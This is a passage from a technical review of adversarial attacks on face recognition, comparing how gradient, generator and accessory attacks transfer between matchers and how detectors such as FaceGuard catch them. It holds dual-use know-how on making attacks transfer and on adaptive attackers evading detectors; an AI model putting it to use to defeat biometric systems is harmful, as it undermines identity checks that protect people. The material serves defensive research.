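Deb and colleagues attribute the low SSIM of PGD and FGSM to their changing every pixel. But they had also raised FGSM's ε from 0.01 to 0.08 to make the attack more effective, which multiplies the variance of the added noise by 64. Take a patch of skin whose brightness has a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, and assume that the perturbation is unrelated to the patch's pattern. With ε on a scale from 0 to 1 and the usual constant c₂ = 58.5, the contrast-and-pattern part of SSIM is:

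$$\frac{2\cdot 10^2+58.5}{2\cdot 10^2+58.5+(255\,\varepsilon)^2}$$

This gives 0.98 for ε = 0.01 and 0.38 for ε = 0.08. If the code measured ε on a scale from −1 to 1, the values would be 0.99 and 0.71. FGSM changes nearly every pixel at both settings, so the drop comes only from the larger change to each pixel.

The PGD code's developers had written it for impersonation, so for obfuscation Deb and colleagues made it alter each photograph to match another person chosen at random, and kept the original parameters. Targeting a particular person makes obfuscation harder and may have reduced PGD's transfer.

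The number of altered pixels also cannot explain why the SSIM scores differ so much between the two goals. PGD scored 0.29 for obfuscation and 0.77 for impersonation, although both versions pulled the photograph towards another person. FGSM scored 0.25 and 0.48. The standard deviation for FGSM impersonation is 0.75, implausibly large for a score that cannot exceed 1, so that entry may contain a misprint.

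A year later, in *FaceGuard*, Deb and colleagues compared six obfuscation attacks on ArcFace. A lower TAR means a stronger attack:

| Attack | ArcFace TAR at a FAR of 0.1% | SSIM (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.82% | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| AdvFaces | 0.17% | 0.89 ± 0.02 |
| PGD | 4.91% | 0.89 ± 0.12 |
| FGSM | 26.23% | 0.83 ± 0.24 |
| DeepFool | 36.18% | 0.91 ± 0.09 |
| Landmark warping | 68.03% | 0.55 ± 0.14 |
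| SemanticAdv | 70.05% | 0.71 ± 0.21 |

PGD and AdvFaces had the same average SSIM, and both made ArcFace reject more than 95% of genuine pairs. DeepFool, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary and uses no facial mask, had the highest SSIM. SemanticAdv, which Deb and colleagues describe as altering only salient regions, had a lower SSIM than all three gradient attacks. In this table, then, attacks that confine their changes to less of the image do not consistently have higher SSIM.

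AdvFaces produced more consistent images than FGSM. FGSM's SSIM averaged 0.83, but its standard deviation was 0.24, compared with 0.02 for AdvFaces, so some FGSM images must have looked much worse than average.

Deb and colleagues designed the *FaceGuard* attack images to evade ArcFace itself, so their results do not update the 2019 transfer results. They also took PGD from a general attack library instead of the impersonation code and used a higher match threshold, which makes obfuscation easier.

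### What helps an attack transfer

For small changes, the transfer of a sign attack such as FGSM is easy to estimate. Let g be the target model's gradient, and let *a* be the share of its L1 mass at pixels where the source model's gradient has the same sign. The estimated rise in the target's loss is:

$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1\,(2a-1)$$

The attack works as well as a white-box one when *a* = 1, keeps only a fifth of that effect when *a* = 0.6, and has no effect when *a* = 0.5. An attacker can compensate with a larger ε, or raise *a* by choosing source models that resemble the target.

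The formula also applies to part of the face. At a fixed ε, leaving out a region improves transfer only if *a* is below 0.5 there, meaning that the two models' gradients disagree over most of the gradient mass. Otherwise, perturbing those pixels would have helped. Restricting the attack to certain regions can still improve transfer under an L2 budget, because the attack can then perturb the remaining pixels more strongly.

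Li and Shao measured how similarity between models affects transfer. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates of momentum FGSM, with a budget of 8 grey levels, when the source and target were different models:

| Source and target | Obfuscation | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Same network design, different training loss | 90.07% to 99.70% | 56.53% to 99.87% |
| Different design, same training loss | 64.03% to 93.57% | 48.03% to 96.33% |
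| Different design and training loss | 45.40% to 95.60% | 23.90% to 81.00% |

The wide ranges show that these labels capture only part of what makes two models similar. Transfer also depends on direction. Obfuscation attacks succeeded 83.33% of the time from ResNet50 to MobileNet-V2 but only 64.03% of the time the other way.

The perturbation budget mattered far more than the attack method. For obfuscation attacks from MobileFace to ResNet50, momentum FGSM succeeded 31.27% of the time with a budget of 4 grey levels and 89.40% with 8. The Attention-aggregated Attack, which targets features from many stages of an earlier attack, reached 36.67% and 93.43%. Li and Shao then added random resizing and averaged gradients over images with altered brightness and over nearby images. With 4 grey levels, this combination reached 55.03%, still well below momentum FGSM's 89.40% with 8.

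Attacks transfer better when they are computed on several source models, even with the same perturbation limit. With a limit of 4 grey levels, momentum FGSM computed on MobileFace alone succeeded against MobileNet-V2 in 40.40% of obfuscation attempts. Adding two more source models raised the success rate to 57.20%.

Attacks that draw on more of the face also transferred somewhat better. When transferred from FaceNet to ArcFace, momentum FGSM succeeded in 45.40% of obfuscation attempts. A method that hides small squares around random facial landmarks at each step, to push the attack towards other features, reached 46.10%, and the Attention-aggregated Attack reached 53.17%. These modest gains suggest that an attack doesn't have to concentrate on a few features to transfer.

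Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, obtained much larger gains by varying the source model's parameters. Their method trains one copy of the source network from its published weights and another from random weights, and saves both at intervals. With 35 rounds of training, the selection rule gives 17 networks, and the attack follows their average gradient. The method also alters the networks' internal feature maps to make them harder to fool while the perturbation is being computed.

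Zhou and colleagues tested impersonation on LFW with a budget of 10 grey levels and 200 steps. All the attacks in this table start from MobileFace:

| Source networks | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | Average of four adversarially trained matchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One published network | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| Published network and the two final copies | 20.3% | 86.7% | 33.6% | 17.8% |
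| All saved networks | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% | 32.9% |
| All saved networks, with altered feature maps | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% | 59.0% |

The success rate on FaceNet rose from 7.5% to 90.8% under the same L∞ budget, and the attack could change any pixel in both cases. Attacks that change every pixel therefore don't necessarily transfer poorly. Zhou and colleagues also report that the images looked about as good as those from other attacks, as measured by LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's features. The full method needs much more computation, though, because each step computes gradients from many networks instead of one.

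The network used to craft an attack also affects how well it transfers. The simplest attack that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded against the other three ordinarily trained matchers in 5.4% to 12.5% of cases when crafted on FaceNet, and in 15.5% to 79.1% when crafted on IRSE50. The 2019 comparison used only FaceNet as its source, so PGD, FGSM and AdvFaces might all have transferred better from another network.

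### Cropping and resizing

Preprocessing can also weaken an attack before the photograph reaches the network. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* isolated this effect by using the same ArcFace network for attack and test and changing only the face detector or the resizing method. It applied three whole-image attacks to 3,000 celebrity photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

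An attack can weaken while its success rate stays high, as happened with LowKey, a gradient attack that limits visible differences and also optimizes a blurred copy. When attacker and target cropped faces with the same detector, the altered photograph had a cosine similarity of −0.58 with the original. Switching the target to the Dlib detector raised the similarity to 0.56, but the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. With the OpenCV detector, the similarity was lower, at 0.39, yet success fell to 66%. Success did not track similarity because each system had its own threshold, set for a lenient false acceptance rate of 5%.

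The resizing method usually made little difference, except when momentum FGSM used nearest-neighbour resizing to compute the attack. The altered photographs then kept a similarity of 0.99 with the originals under the three other resizing methods. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only one pixel from each block, so only the kept pixels have a gradient and the attack changes only those. If the target instead averages blocks of 25 pixels, changing one pixel in a block by 8 grey levels moves the average by only 0.32.

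This does not explain why the similarity was still 0.87 when the target also used nearest-neighbour resizing. The loss may have contributed, because it compares the photograph with itself and so starts with a zero gradient.

Attackers can prepare for unknown preprocessing by averaging the loss over several versions of it. Averaging over nine versions at each step raised success against the OpenCV detector from 66% to 90% for LowKey and from 69% to 89% for momentum FGSM. It weakened the attack when attacker and target used the same detector. In that case, LowKey still succeeded every time, but its similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.17.

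The study reports an average PSNR of about 12.5 decibels both with and without this change, as evidence that the attacks were equally visible. But altering pixels by at most 12 grey levels, the largest budget in the study, cannot push PSNR below 26.5 decibels on the usual scale. The fact that the budgets stayed the same is therefore better evidence of equal visibility than the PSNR figures.

An attack can weaken even when the attacker knows the whole system, because the perturbation may move the face box that the detector draws. When the detector was run again on the altered photographs, its new boxes overlapped the old ones by 93% to 94%. That small shift raised LowKey's similarity from −0.58 to −0.30. A region attack around the eyes or mouth could also move the box, but these experiments did not include one.

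### Small changes everywhere or large changes in one place

Tong and colleagues compared whole-image PGD with perturbations shaped like eyeglass frames, stickers and face masks. PGD could change each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels and took 40 steps. The accessory attacks could use the full brightness range and took 200 steps.

Whole-image and regional attacks can have very different perturbation budgets. On a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, changing every value by 8 grey levels out of 255 gives an L2 norm of 12, with values scaled to 0–1. Stickers on the cheeks and forehead covering 20% of the image would give a norm of 68 if they changed each value there by 100 levels.

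With full knowledge of a closed-set system, every obfuscation attack succeeded at least 94% of the time. Larger differences appeared when the attacker knew neither the target's network design nor its training data:

| Target | PGD | Eyeglass frames | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace, closed-set | 40% | 23% | 5% | 26% |
| VGGFace, open-set | 26% | 79% | 56% | 67% |
| FaceNet, closed-set | 83% | 13% | 1% | 30% |
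| FaceNet, open-set | 55% | 54% | 13% | 62% |

PGD succeeded most often on both closed-set systems, but every accessory attack beat it on open-set VGGFace. Each figure comes from 100 photographs, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The accessory attacks' advantage over PGD on VGGFace is much larger than that, but the differences between PGD, eyeglass frames and face masks on open-set FaceNet are not.

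Accessory attacks may succeed partly because they cover the face. Hiding the mouth and nose can lower a similarity score below the threshold whatever the mask's pattern. The impersonation results fit this explanation, because covering a face does not by itself make it match a particular stranger. Against closed-set systems that the attacker knew nothing about, accessory impersonation succeeded in at most 2% of cases, compared with 11% to 23% for PGD. Testing plain accessories of the same shape would show how much of the effect comes from covering the face.

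Momentum and multiple source models helped PGD much more than they helped stickers. Together they raised PGD's obfuscation success from 35% to 90% when the target was ArcFace50 and its training data was known. They raised the success of stickers by at most 4 percentage points on any of the five targets.

Accessory attacks did better when one perturbation had to work on many faces. When the attacker had full knowledge of open-set FaceNet, a PGD perturbation shared by 20 faces succeeded 2% of the time. Shared eyeglass frames reached 100%, face masks 98% and stickers 90%. A large change mostly replaces the pixels beneath it, so it looks similar on every face, whereas a change of 8 levels leaves each person's features almost intact.

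Because the size and location of the perturbed region vary together, these experiments cannot show whether, for example, the eyes are a better target than the cheeks at the same perturbation budget.

### Designing a fair test

To isolate the effect of the perturbation's location, researchers would change only the mask between runs. They would keep the same photographs, loss, source models and number of steps, and would set the step size to a fixed fraction of the budget. For obfuscation, the loss would use a second photograph of the person and the test would use a third, so that the gallery image is not used to compute the perturbation. The researchers would save each result as an ordinary image file and repeat face detection and cropping before testing it.

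Four masks would separate location from area:

- the whole face
- the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth
- an equal area of cheek and forehead
- the same number of pixels scattered over the face

If perturbing the facial features works better than perturbing an equal area of skin, location matters. If perturbing scattered pixels works just as well as perturbing the features, changing a few pixels more strongly may be enough, wherever they are.

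Testing at a single budget could favour either whole-image or regional attacks, because confining an attack to a region raises the L∞ norm it needs but can lower the L2 norm. The test should therefore include several budgets under each norm, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels for L∞. Plotting success against SSIM would then show which attack works best at equal visibility. Deb and colleagues drew such a curve for AdvFaces impersonation, but not for PGD or FGSM. Success rose as SSIM fell. Human viewers should also judge a sample of the images.

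The results should cover several unseen matchers and give similarity scores as well as success rates. Each person should count equally, so that someone with hundreds of photographs does not dominate the average. Researchers should estimate uncertainty by resampling people rather than image pairs.

AdvFaces needs a separate comparison because its trained generator has no attack steps to match. Researchers could measure the L2 norm of each change it makes, then run PGD on the same photograph with that norm and the same source model. A second PGD run could alter only the pixels that AdvFaces changes most. If this masked version transferred as well as AdvFaces and better than unmasked PGD, the choice of pixels would explain AdvFaces' advantage. If both PGD versions transferred equally well but worse than AdvFaces, the more likely explanation would be that the generator had learned from many faces.

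## How detectors respond to spread-out and concentrated changes

A detector is a classifier that labels an incoming photograph as ordinary or adversarial before the face matcher compares it. Detectors trained on whole-image attacks often miss attacks that concentrate their changes on a few facial features. The location of the changes explains only part of these failures, because detectors also fail when an attack covers the same area as the training attacks but its noise has a different strength or texture.

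### What the two kinds of attack leave behind

A whole-image attack leaves weak evidence almost everywhere. If neighbouring pixels on a smooth cheek differ by at most 1 grey level, FGSM with a budget of 5 can leave two of them about 10 levels apart by raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5. Camera noise or a skin pore could produce the same difference in a single pair, but a detector can combine the evidence from thousands of pairs across the face.

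A concentrated attack leaves much of the face nearly unchanged, so those parts contain little evidence for a detector. The evidence is concentrated in a few stronger anomalies, such as an odd patch of colour beside an eye. These stand out more from their surroundings, but make-up, shadows or the rims of glasses can look similar.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* measured how unevenly attacks distribute their changes. The region that the matcher crops and aligns covered 60.7% of the image. Momentum FGSM put 62.3% of its squared perturbation there, which is almost an even spread. An attack that shifts its budget towards the face put 97.2% there, so an average pixel inside the crop carried about 22 times as much squared change as one outside. A version with the same limit for every pixel still put 78.5% inside, so equal limits do not guarantee equal changes. These figures do not show how the change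 was distributed within the crop, which is much larger than the eyes, nose and mouth.

### Averaging the evidence or taking the maximum

Many detectors divide the image into a grid, compute a score for each cell and combine the scores into one. This last step, called pooling, can hide a concentrated attack. Take a grid of 10 by 10 cells in which positive scores indicate an attack. If 8 cells score +5 and the other 92 score −1, the average is:

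$$\frac{8\times 5 + 92\times(-1)}{100} = -0.52$$

Detectors that average the cells' scores or take a vote across the cells label the image ordinary, while a detector that takes the maximum score gets +5 and raises an alarm.

For weak evidence in every cell, averaging works better. Suppose the cell scores of ordinary images vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 100 cells then has a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the maximum is typically about 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The table shows how far two attacks would move each result, measured in its own standard deviations:

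| Effect of the attack | Shift in the average | Shift in the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 to all 100 cells | 5 | 1.2 |
| Adds 5 to one cell | 0.5 | 5.8 |

*Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) compared pooling rules on two attacks that use GANs. Adv-Makeup adds make-up around the eyes, and AMT-GAN transfers a make-up style to the face. The figures are AUC scores, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%.

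| Pooling rule | Adv-Makeup | AMT-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 89.8% | 81.9% |
| Vote | 87.5% | 80.4% |
| Maximum | 95.1% | 88.4% |

Taking the maximum did not noticeably harm the detection of whole-image attacks. The AUC rose from 99.2% to 99.7% for FGSM and fell from 96.8% to 96.2% for TIM, another gradient attack. The large size of the cells may explain this. The detector reduces a 256 by 256 colour image to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell corresponds to about 4,000 pixel values. The network can combine weak evidence from all of these values before it computes the cell's score, so the maximum is taken over 49 fairly reliable scores.

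### Training on one kind of attack and testing on another

In *FaceGuard*, Deb and colleagues tested whether detectors recognize attacks missing from their training. Some detectors were trained only on FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, and others on all six attacks in the study. The test set contained 9,164 ordinary LFW photographs and 9,164 attacked ones for each attack, so a detector that calls every image ordinary scores 50%.

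The table compares a plain binary classifier, which examines the photograph itself, with a small network that examines a face matcher's internal features:

| Attack | Binary classifier, three gradient attacks | Binary classifier, all six | Matcher features, three gradient attacks | Matcher features, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.51% | 98.94% | 78.35% | 63.58% |
| PGD | 92.21% | 97.91% | 82.52% | 76.28% |
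| DeepFool | 94.12% | 95.87% | 91.21% | 81.78% |
| AdvFaces | 68.63% | 92.69% | 55.57% | 88.38% |
| Landmark warping | 50.00% | 99.92% | 50.00% | 51.97% |
| SemanticAdv | 50.21% | 99.92% | 50.00% | 52.98% |

Each accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of ordinary photographs the binary classifier labels correctly and the share of attacks it catches. The ordinary photographs are the same in every row, and even if the classifier caught every FGSM image, its accuracy on FGSM means it must have labelled at least 89% of the ordinary photographs correctly. Its 68.63% accuracy on AdvFaces therefore means it caught only 37% to 48% of the AdvFaces images. It flagged warped faces exactly as often as ordinary ones.

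Warped and redrawn faces contained evidence of the attack, since the same classifier detected them almost perfectly once it had trained on examples. The matcher's features may not preserve that evidence. Even with all six attacks in training, the detector that relied on those features stayed near 50% for warping and SemanticAdv. Deb and colleagues concluded that the features mainly represent the person's identity. More training examples can correct the classifier's failure on unfamiliar attacks, but they probably can't correct the failure of a detector that relies on the matcher's features.

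Accuracy also fell in the reverse case, when detectors trained on AdvFaces, warping and SemanticAdv were tested on the gradient attacks. One detector, SmartBox, had the same accuracies whichever attacks were available for training, but they were only 51% to 63%.

### How much of the failure comes from location

The cross-attack test cannot isolate the effect of where an attack changes the image, because the attacks also change it in different ways. AdvFaces adds a perturbation, as FGSM does, while landmark warping moves existing pixels and SemanticAdv redraws the whole image. Of the three unseen attacks, the binary classifier did best on AdvFaces, even though that attack's strongest changes fall on a few facial features. This suggests that how an attack altered the image mattered more than where.

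Detectors can also fail when the attack used in training and the attack used in testing can both change the whole image. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on FGSM images, with each pixel changed by at most 5 grey levels, and tested it on 1,000 faces from each of several attacks. It caught 99.9% of PGD images but only 49.2% of TIM images. A detector trained on PGD caught 6.8% of TIM images. TIM smooths the gradient before taking its sign, so neighbouring pixels tend to change in the same direction, and the noise forms blotches instead of fine grain.

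Changing only the strength of the noise can have an even larger effect. A detector trained on FGSM with a budget of 15 grey levels caught every image at that strength, 81.2% at 10 and none at 5. A detector trained at 5 caught every image at 10 and 15, but only 54.3% at 3. A detector trained on strong noise across the whole image may therefore miss a concentrated attack partly because most of the image contains weaker noise than any of its training examples. Training on the faintest noise does not reliably solve this, because the detectors trained at 1 and 2 levels gave erratic results.

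The size of the altered area probably matters too. *RLDF* (2026), a benchmark for deepfakes that alter only part of a face, tested detectors on separate regions. Five of the detectors were 64% to 77% accurate when only the eyes had changed and 85% to 93% accurate when the full face had. Xception, one of the five, did about as well on changes to the eyes, nose and mouth together (86%) as on changes to the full face (85%). The edits were visible and made by image generators, so the figures may not apply to faint adversarial noise.

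Some detectors perform similarly on spread-out and local changes when they have trained on both. Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, built one from the layers of a face matcher. For each layer *i*, they compared the photograph's features φᵢ with the average features μᵢ of 40,000 ordinary faces:

$$\Psi_i = \sum_z \frac{|\phi_{i,z}-\mu_{i,z}|}{|\phi_{i,z}|+|\mu_{i,z}|}$$

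Dividing by the size of the features keeps the largest ones from dominating the sum. For example, a change from 1 to 3 adds 0.5, as does a change from 100 to 300. The VGG-Face matcher gave 20 such distances per photograph, and a second classifier used them to decide whether the image was distorted.

The classifier trained on five distortions. Two covered the whole image (black grid lines and random bit errors), and three blacked out the eyes, brows or beard area. On one set of photographs, its accuracy was 99.7% to 99.9% for all five. On another, it was 84.4% and 85.4% for the two whole-image distortions and 84.4% to 86.8% for the three local ones. These distortions were much cruder than those AdvFaces produces, but the small differences in accuracy suggest that a detector can detect both kinds if its training includes them.

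Masked gradient attacks would allow a cleaner test. In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) confined FGSM and PGD to chosen regions. Masking made the altered images more similar to the originals but modestly lowered the attacks' success. Researchers could train a detector on the unmasked versions and test it on the masked ones, once at the same strength per pixel and once with the same L2 norm. If it failed both times, differences between attack methods could not explain the failure.

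### How FaceGuard generates its own training attacks

FaceGuard's generator creates new adversarial faces throughout training instead of relying on a fixed list of attacks, and its detector learns to tell these faces from ordinary photographs. The generator uses the same kinds of loss as AdvFaces, but it also receives a list *z* of 128 random numbers so that it can produce many perturbations for one photograph.

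A generator could simply ignore the random numbers, so Deb and colleagues added a diversity loss. For two random lists, z₁ and z₂, it is:

$$L_{\text{diversity}} = -\frac{\|G(x,z_1)-G(x,z_2)\|_1}{\|z_1-z_2\|_1}$$

The loss is −3 if the lists differ by 100 and the two perturbations by 300, and 0 if the perturbations are identical. Because the generator is trained to lower its loss, this term encourages different perturbations. The objective in the paper's main text subtracts the term, which would reward identical perturbations, but the algorithm listing adds it, as the stated purpose requires.

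The generator trains to fool its discriminator but not the detector, which is a separate network. This matters because a generator that succeeds against a network leaves it unable to tell the two kinds of image apart. Deb and colleagues compared several training arrangements:

| How the detector trained | Accuracy on AdvFaces | Average over six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| On the six known attacks, without a generator | 91.72% | 97.12% |
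| With a generator but no diversity loss | 95.42% | 98.23% |
| With a generator and the diversity loss | 99.84% | 99.81% |
| On images from a generator that had finished training | 52.01% | not reported |
| As the generator's discriminator | 50.00% | not reported |

Training the detector alongside the generator made the largest difference. The generator's perturbations change from step to step during training, and the detector trains on all these versions. Once the generator is finished, its output varies only with the random numbers.

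FaceGuard's generator and AdvFaces were trained on the same photographs, with FaceNet as the matcher, the same weights on the shared losses and the same ε of 3, so they probably concentrate their changes on similar features. Yet a detector trained on the finished generator's images could barely recognize AdvFaces (52.01%). Similar locations were therefore not enough for the detector to generalize.

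This similarity also makes AdvFaces a less demanding test of the full system than the word "unseen" implies. The 99.85% accuracy on FGSM, PGD and DeepFool is better evidence, because FaceGuard's generator does not use their methods. The detector missed 46 of 54,984 adversarial images, 44 of them warped faces and 2 from AdvFaces. Average accuracy was 98.73% on CelebA and 99.35% on FFHQ, two other collections of face photographs. Smaller perturbations were harder to detect.

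### What 28 false alarms mean in use

FaceGuard wrongly flagged 28 of the 9,164 ordinary photographs, or 0.31%. That is a small share, but in most deployments ordinary photographs greatly outnumber attacks. Suppose a system receives a million probes, of which 100 are adversarial:

| Probes | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | about 100 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | about 3,055 |

Only about 3% of alarms are true (100 of roughly 3,155). Because the false-alarm rate is based on just 28 errors, chance variation alone gives this share a 95% range of about 2% to 5%. The share also depends strongly on how common attacks are, and would be about 77% if 1% of probes were adversarial.

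If 100 of every million probes were attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.01% for half the alarms to be true. The LFW test is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if FaceGuard had flagged none of the 9,164 photographs, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.03%, or more than 300 false alarms per million probes.

False alarms may also affect some users repeatedly. FaceGuard tended to flag ordinary faces in extreme poses, so a badly placed camera could produce many more false alarms than average. The effect on users depends on what the system does with a flagged image. FaceGuard sends it to a purifier instead of rejecting it, so a false alarm need not lock anyone out.

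### Training on artificial noise

The detector of Wang and colleagues needs neither attacked images nor a face matcher for its training. They left half of the ordinary photographs unchanged and added artificial noise to the rest. For gradient attacks, they used two patterns with a limit of 5 grey levels, sometimes adding them together:

- **Point noise** changes each point in its own random direction.
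- **Block noise** gives a small neighbourhood of pixels the same random change.

For GAN attacks, Wang and colleagues added patches of gradually changing colour near the eyes, nose and mouth. A program found places in these areas where brightness changed sharply, selected a few at random and added patches measuring 2 to 25 pixels per side. The researchers chose these places because they expected GAN attacks to leave colour errors in detailed parts of the face.

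To make the detector less likely to classify everything unfamiliar as ordinary, they also estimated during training how the features of ordinary faces vary, generated artificial features at the edge of that range and trained the detector to classify them as outliers.

Detectors trained on only one pattern had these AUC scores on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity photographs:

| Training pattern | FGSM | TIM | Adv-Makeup | AMT-GAN |
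|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point noise | 99.6% | 64.5% | 50.8% | 50.1% |
| Block noise | 81.4% | 98.9% | 76.5% | 62.3% |
| Colour patches | 65.5% | 70.7% | 85.5% | 78.0% |

Training on block noise prepared the detector for Adv-Makeup much better than training on point noise. Neither pattern targets the eyes, so the texture of the noise alone made a large difference. Colour patches near the facial features worked better still, but they differ from block noise in texture and location, and their changes can be much larger.

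With all three patterns and maximum pooling, the detector had an AUC of 99.7% to 100% on LFW and 91.7% to 99.7% on CelebA-HQ for eight gradient attacks. Its AUC was 96.6% for Adv-Makeup and 89.7% for AMT-GAN. The detector also recognized attacks that use stickers (99.8%), eyeglasses (92.4%) and face masks (98.6%).

Most of the gradient attacks in this test were too weak to be a threat. In a separate check with the same budget of 5 grey levels, none of seven attacks fooled ArcFace in more than 1.72% of cases. Their settings may have been poor, since Li and Shao's momentum FGSM fooled ArcFace every time with a budget of 8. Weak noise is harder to detect, so stronger versions of these attacks would probably be easier to catch. But the results do not show how the detector handles small, well-optimized perturbations.

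The detector's accuracy also depends on its training photographs. Wang and colleagues report that the version trained on LFW failed to detect adversarial faces made from CelebA-HQ. A system with different cameras or image compression might therefore need a detector trained on its own photographs.

### Making the training noise sparse

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, developed this approach further with a method that turns whole-image noise into local noise. Perturbation Forgery runs FGSM on 1,000 images and estimates the average μ and covariance Σ of the resulting noise. The covariance describes how the changes to different pixels vary together. For each batch of training images, the method shifts both estimates by random amounts, draws new noise η and applies a mask *M*:

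$$\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu+\alpha m,\; \Sigma+\beta V), \qquad x' = x + M\odot\eta$$

Here *m* and *V* are random, and α and β set the size of the shifts. To build the mask, two other networks mark the important areas of the image, and an edge filter keeps only the points in those areas where brightness changes sharply. The noise therefore falls at scattered points on prominent features.

The 2024 paper compares the method with the 2023 self-perturbation detector. These are AUC scores:

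| Attack | 2023 detector | Perturbation Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| TIPIM (gradient attack) | 92.56% | 98.85% |
| Stickers | 99.75% | 99.99% |
| Eyeglasses | 92.44% | 99.99% |
| Face mask | 98.63% | 99.99% |
| Adv-Makeup | 96.57% | 97.62% |
| AMT-GAN | 89.69% | 92.16% |

The results may not be fully comparable. The 2023 paper reports an AUC of 100% for TIPIM on LFW, but with a budget of 5 grey levels instead of 4. For the three accessory attacks, the older detector's figures match those from 2023 after rounding, but one paper lists VGGFace2 as the source of the photographs and the other lists LFW.

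Tests on everyday photographs give more direct evidence about concentration. Without the edge filter, the training noise filled the marked areas densely. The AUC hardly changed for CDA, a GAN attack with relatively even noise (98.78% to 98.68%), but it fell from 92–97% to 52–72% for four generative attacks with more local noise. Removing either of the two networks that mark important areas lowered the scores by less than 2 percentage points. For these attacks, training on sparse noise mattered much more than which method chose the area, though no test removed both networks at once.

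EPSAD, an older detector, was also worse at detecting attacks with more local noise. Its AUC was 99.89% for PGD and 96.74% for CDA, but 69.97% and 72.65% for two GAN attacks whose noise was more local. Its AUC for one diffusion attack was only 15.07%, which means it usually gave attacked images lower suspicion scores than original images.

The 2024 paper also argues that random shifts around FGSM's noise can cover the noise of every attack. This does not follow from the paper's definition of closeness, under which two noise distributions are close if the distance between them is below some positive number. Any two distributions a finite distance apart meet that condition. The support for the method therefore comes from its results on the attacks tested.

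A detector with a high AUC can also have an impractical false-alarm rate. Suppose it rates 1% of ordinary photographs as more suspicious than every attack, and the other 99% as less suspicious than any attack. Its AUC is 99%, but to catch even one attack it must also flag that 1%, which would produce about 10,000 false alarms in a million probes.

### Detectors for many kinds of attack

Several newer detectors cover both digital attacks and physical ones, such as masks held or worn in front of the camera. *Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks* (2021) sorted 25 attack types into four groups and gave each group its own branch of the network. At a threshold that flags 0.2% of ordinary faces, the detector caught 94.73% of attacks of known types. When training left out 8 types, it caught 80.68% of attacks of those types. The omitted types came from all four groups, so training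 probably included attacks similar to each, and detection of an entirely new kind of attack could be worse. In the earlier example of 100 attacks per million probes, this threshold would give about 2,000 false alarms and, if the attacks were of the omitted types, about 81 true ones.

*Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2024) introduced a dataset that uses the same people in physical and digital attacks, which makes it harder for a detector to rely on identity. The paper's detector combines images with written descriptions of the attack classes. In *Mixture-of-Attack-Experts with Class Regularization for Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues improved on earlier results by pushing the features of real and fake faces further apart. They note that detectors often overlook attacks that differ greatly from common patterns. In FaceGuard's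 cross-attack test, training on more attack types together reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Attackers who know the detector

Most of these tests use attacks designed to fool only the matcher. An adaptive attacker looks for a change that both fools the matcher and evades the detector. Tests without such an attacker therefore overstate security. Kilany and Mahfouz note that earlier research has bypassed many detection schemes.

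The 2024 study included one adaptive test, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The attacks had full access to both the classifier and the detector, and gave equal weight to fooling each. The detector's AUC was 90% to 92%, compared with more than 99% for ordinary attacks on the same photographs. The detector still usually scored attacked images as more suspicious than clean ones, but the study tried only one balance between the two goals and did not report how many images fooled both networks. The test is also weak evidence of how well the detector would handle adaptive attacks on face images.

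An adaptive attacker can also choose where to change the image. The attacker has reason to spread the changes out if the detector looks only for strong local anomalies, and to concentrate them if it relies on an overall average. Using both kinds of evidence leaves the attacker fewer options, although the attacker can adapt to the combination too. A useful test would fix the false-alarm rate, let the attacker vary the location and strength of the changes, and count the images that both pass the detector and fool the matcher.

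## Removing perturbations and training matchers to resist them

Once a detector flags a photograph, the system can reject it or use a purifier to remove the perturbation before matching. Developers can also train the matcher to resist attacks. Each defence relies on an assumption about how large the attacker's changes are or how much of the face they cover, and an attack that breaks the assumption can get through.

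### FaceGuard's purifier

The purifier in FaceGuard is a neural network with almost the same design as the generator that produces FaceGuard's training attacks. It receives an attacked photograph and outputs an estimate of the perturbation, which the system subtracts:

$$x_{\text{pur}} = x_{\text{adv}} - \mathrm{Pur}(x_{\text{adv}})$$

If an attack raised a pixel from 120 to 126 and the purifier estimates a change of 5, the purified value is 121.

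Deb and colleagues trained the purifier with three losses:

$$L_{\text{recovery}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[F(x, x_{\text{pur}})\big]$$

$$L_{\text{perceptual}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|x_{\text{pur}}-x\|_1 + \|\mathrm{Pur}(x_{\text{adv}})\|_2\big]$$

$$L_{\text{bonafide}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x_{\text{pur}})\big]$$

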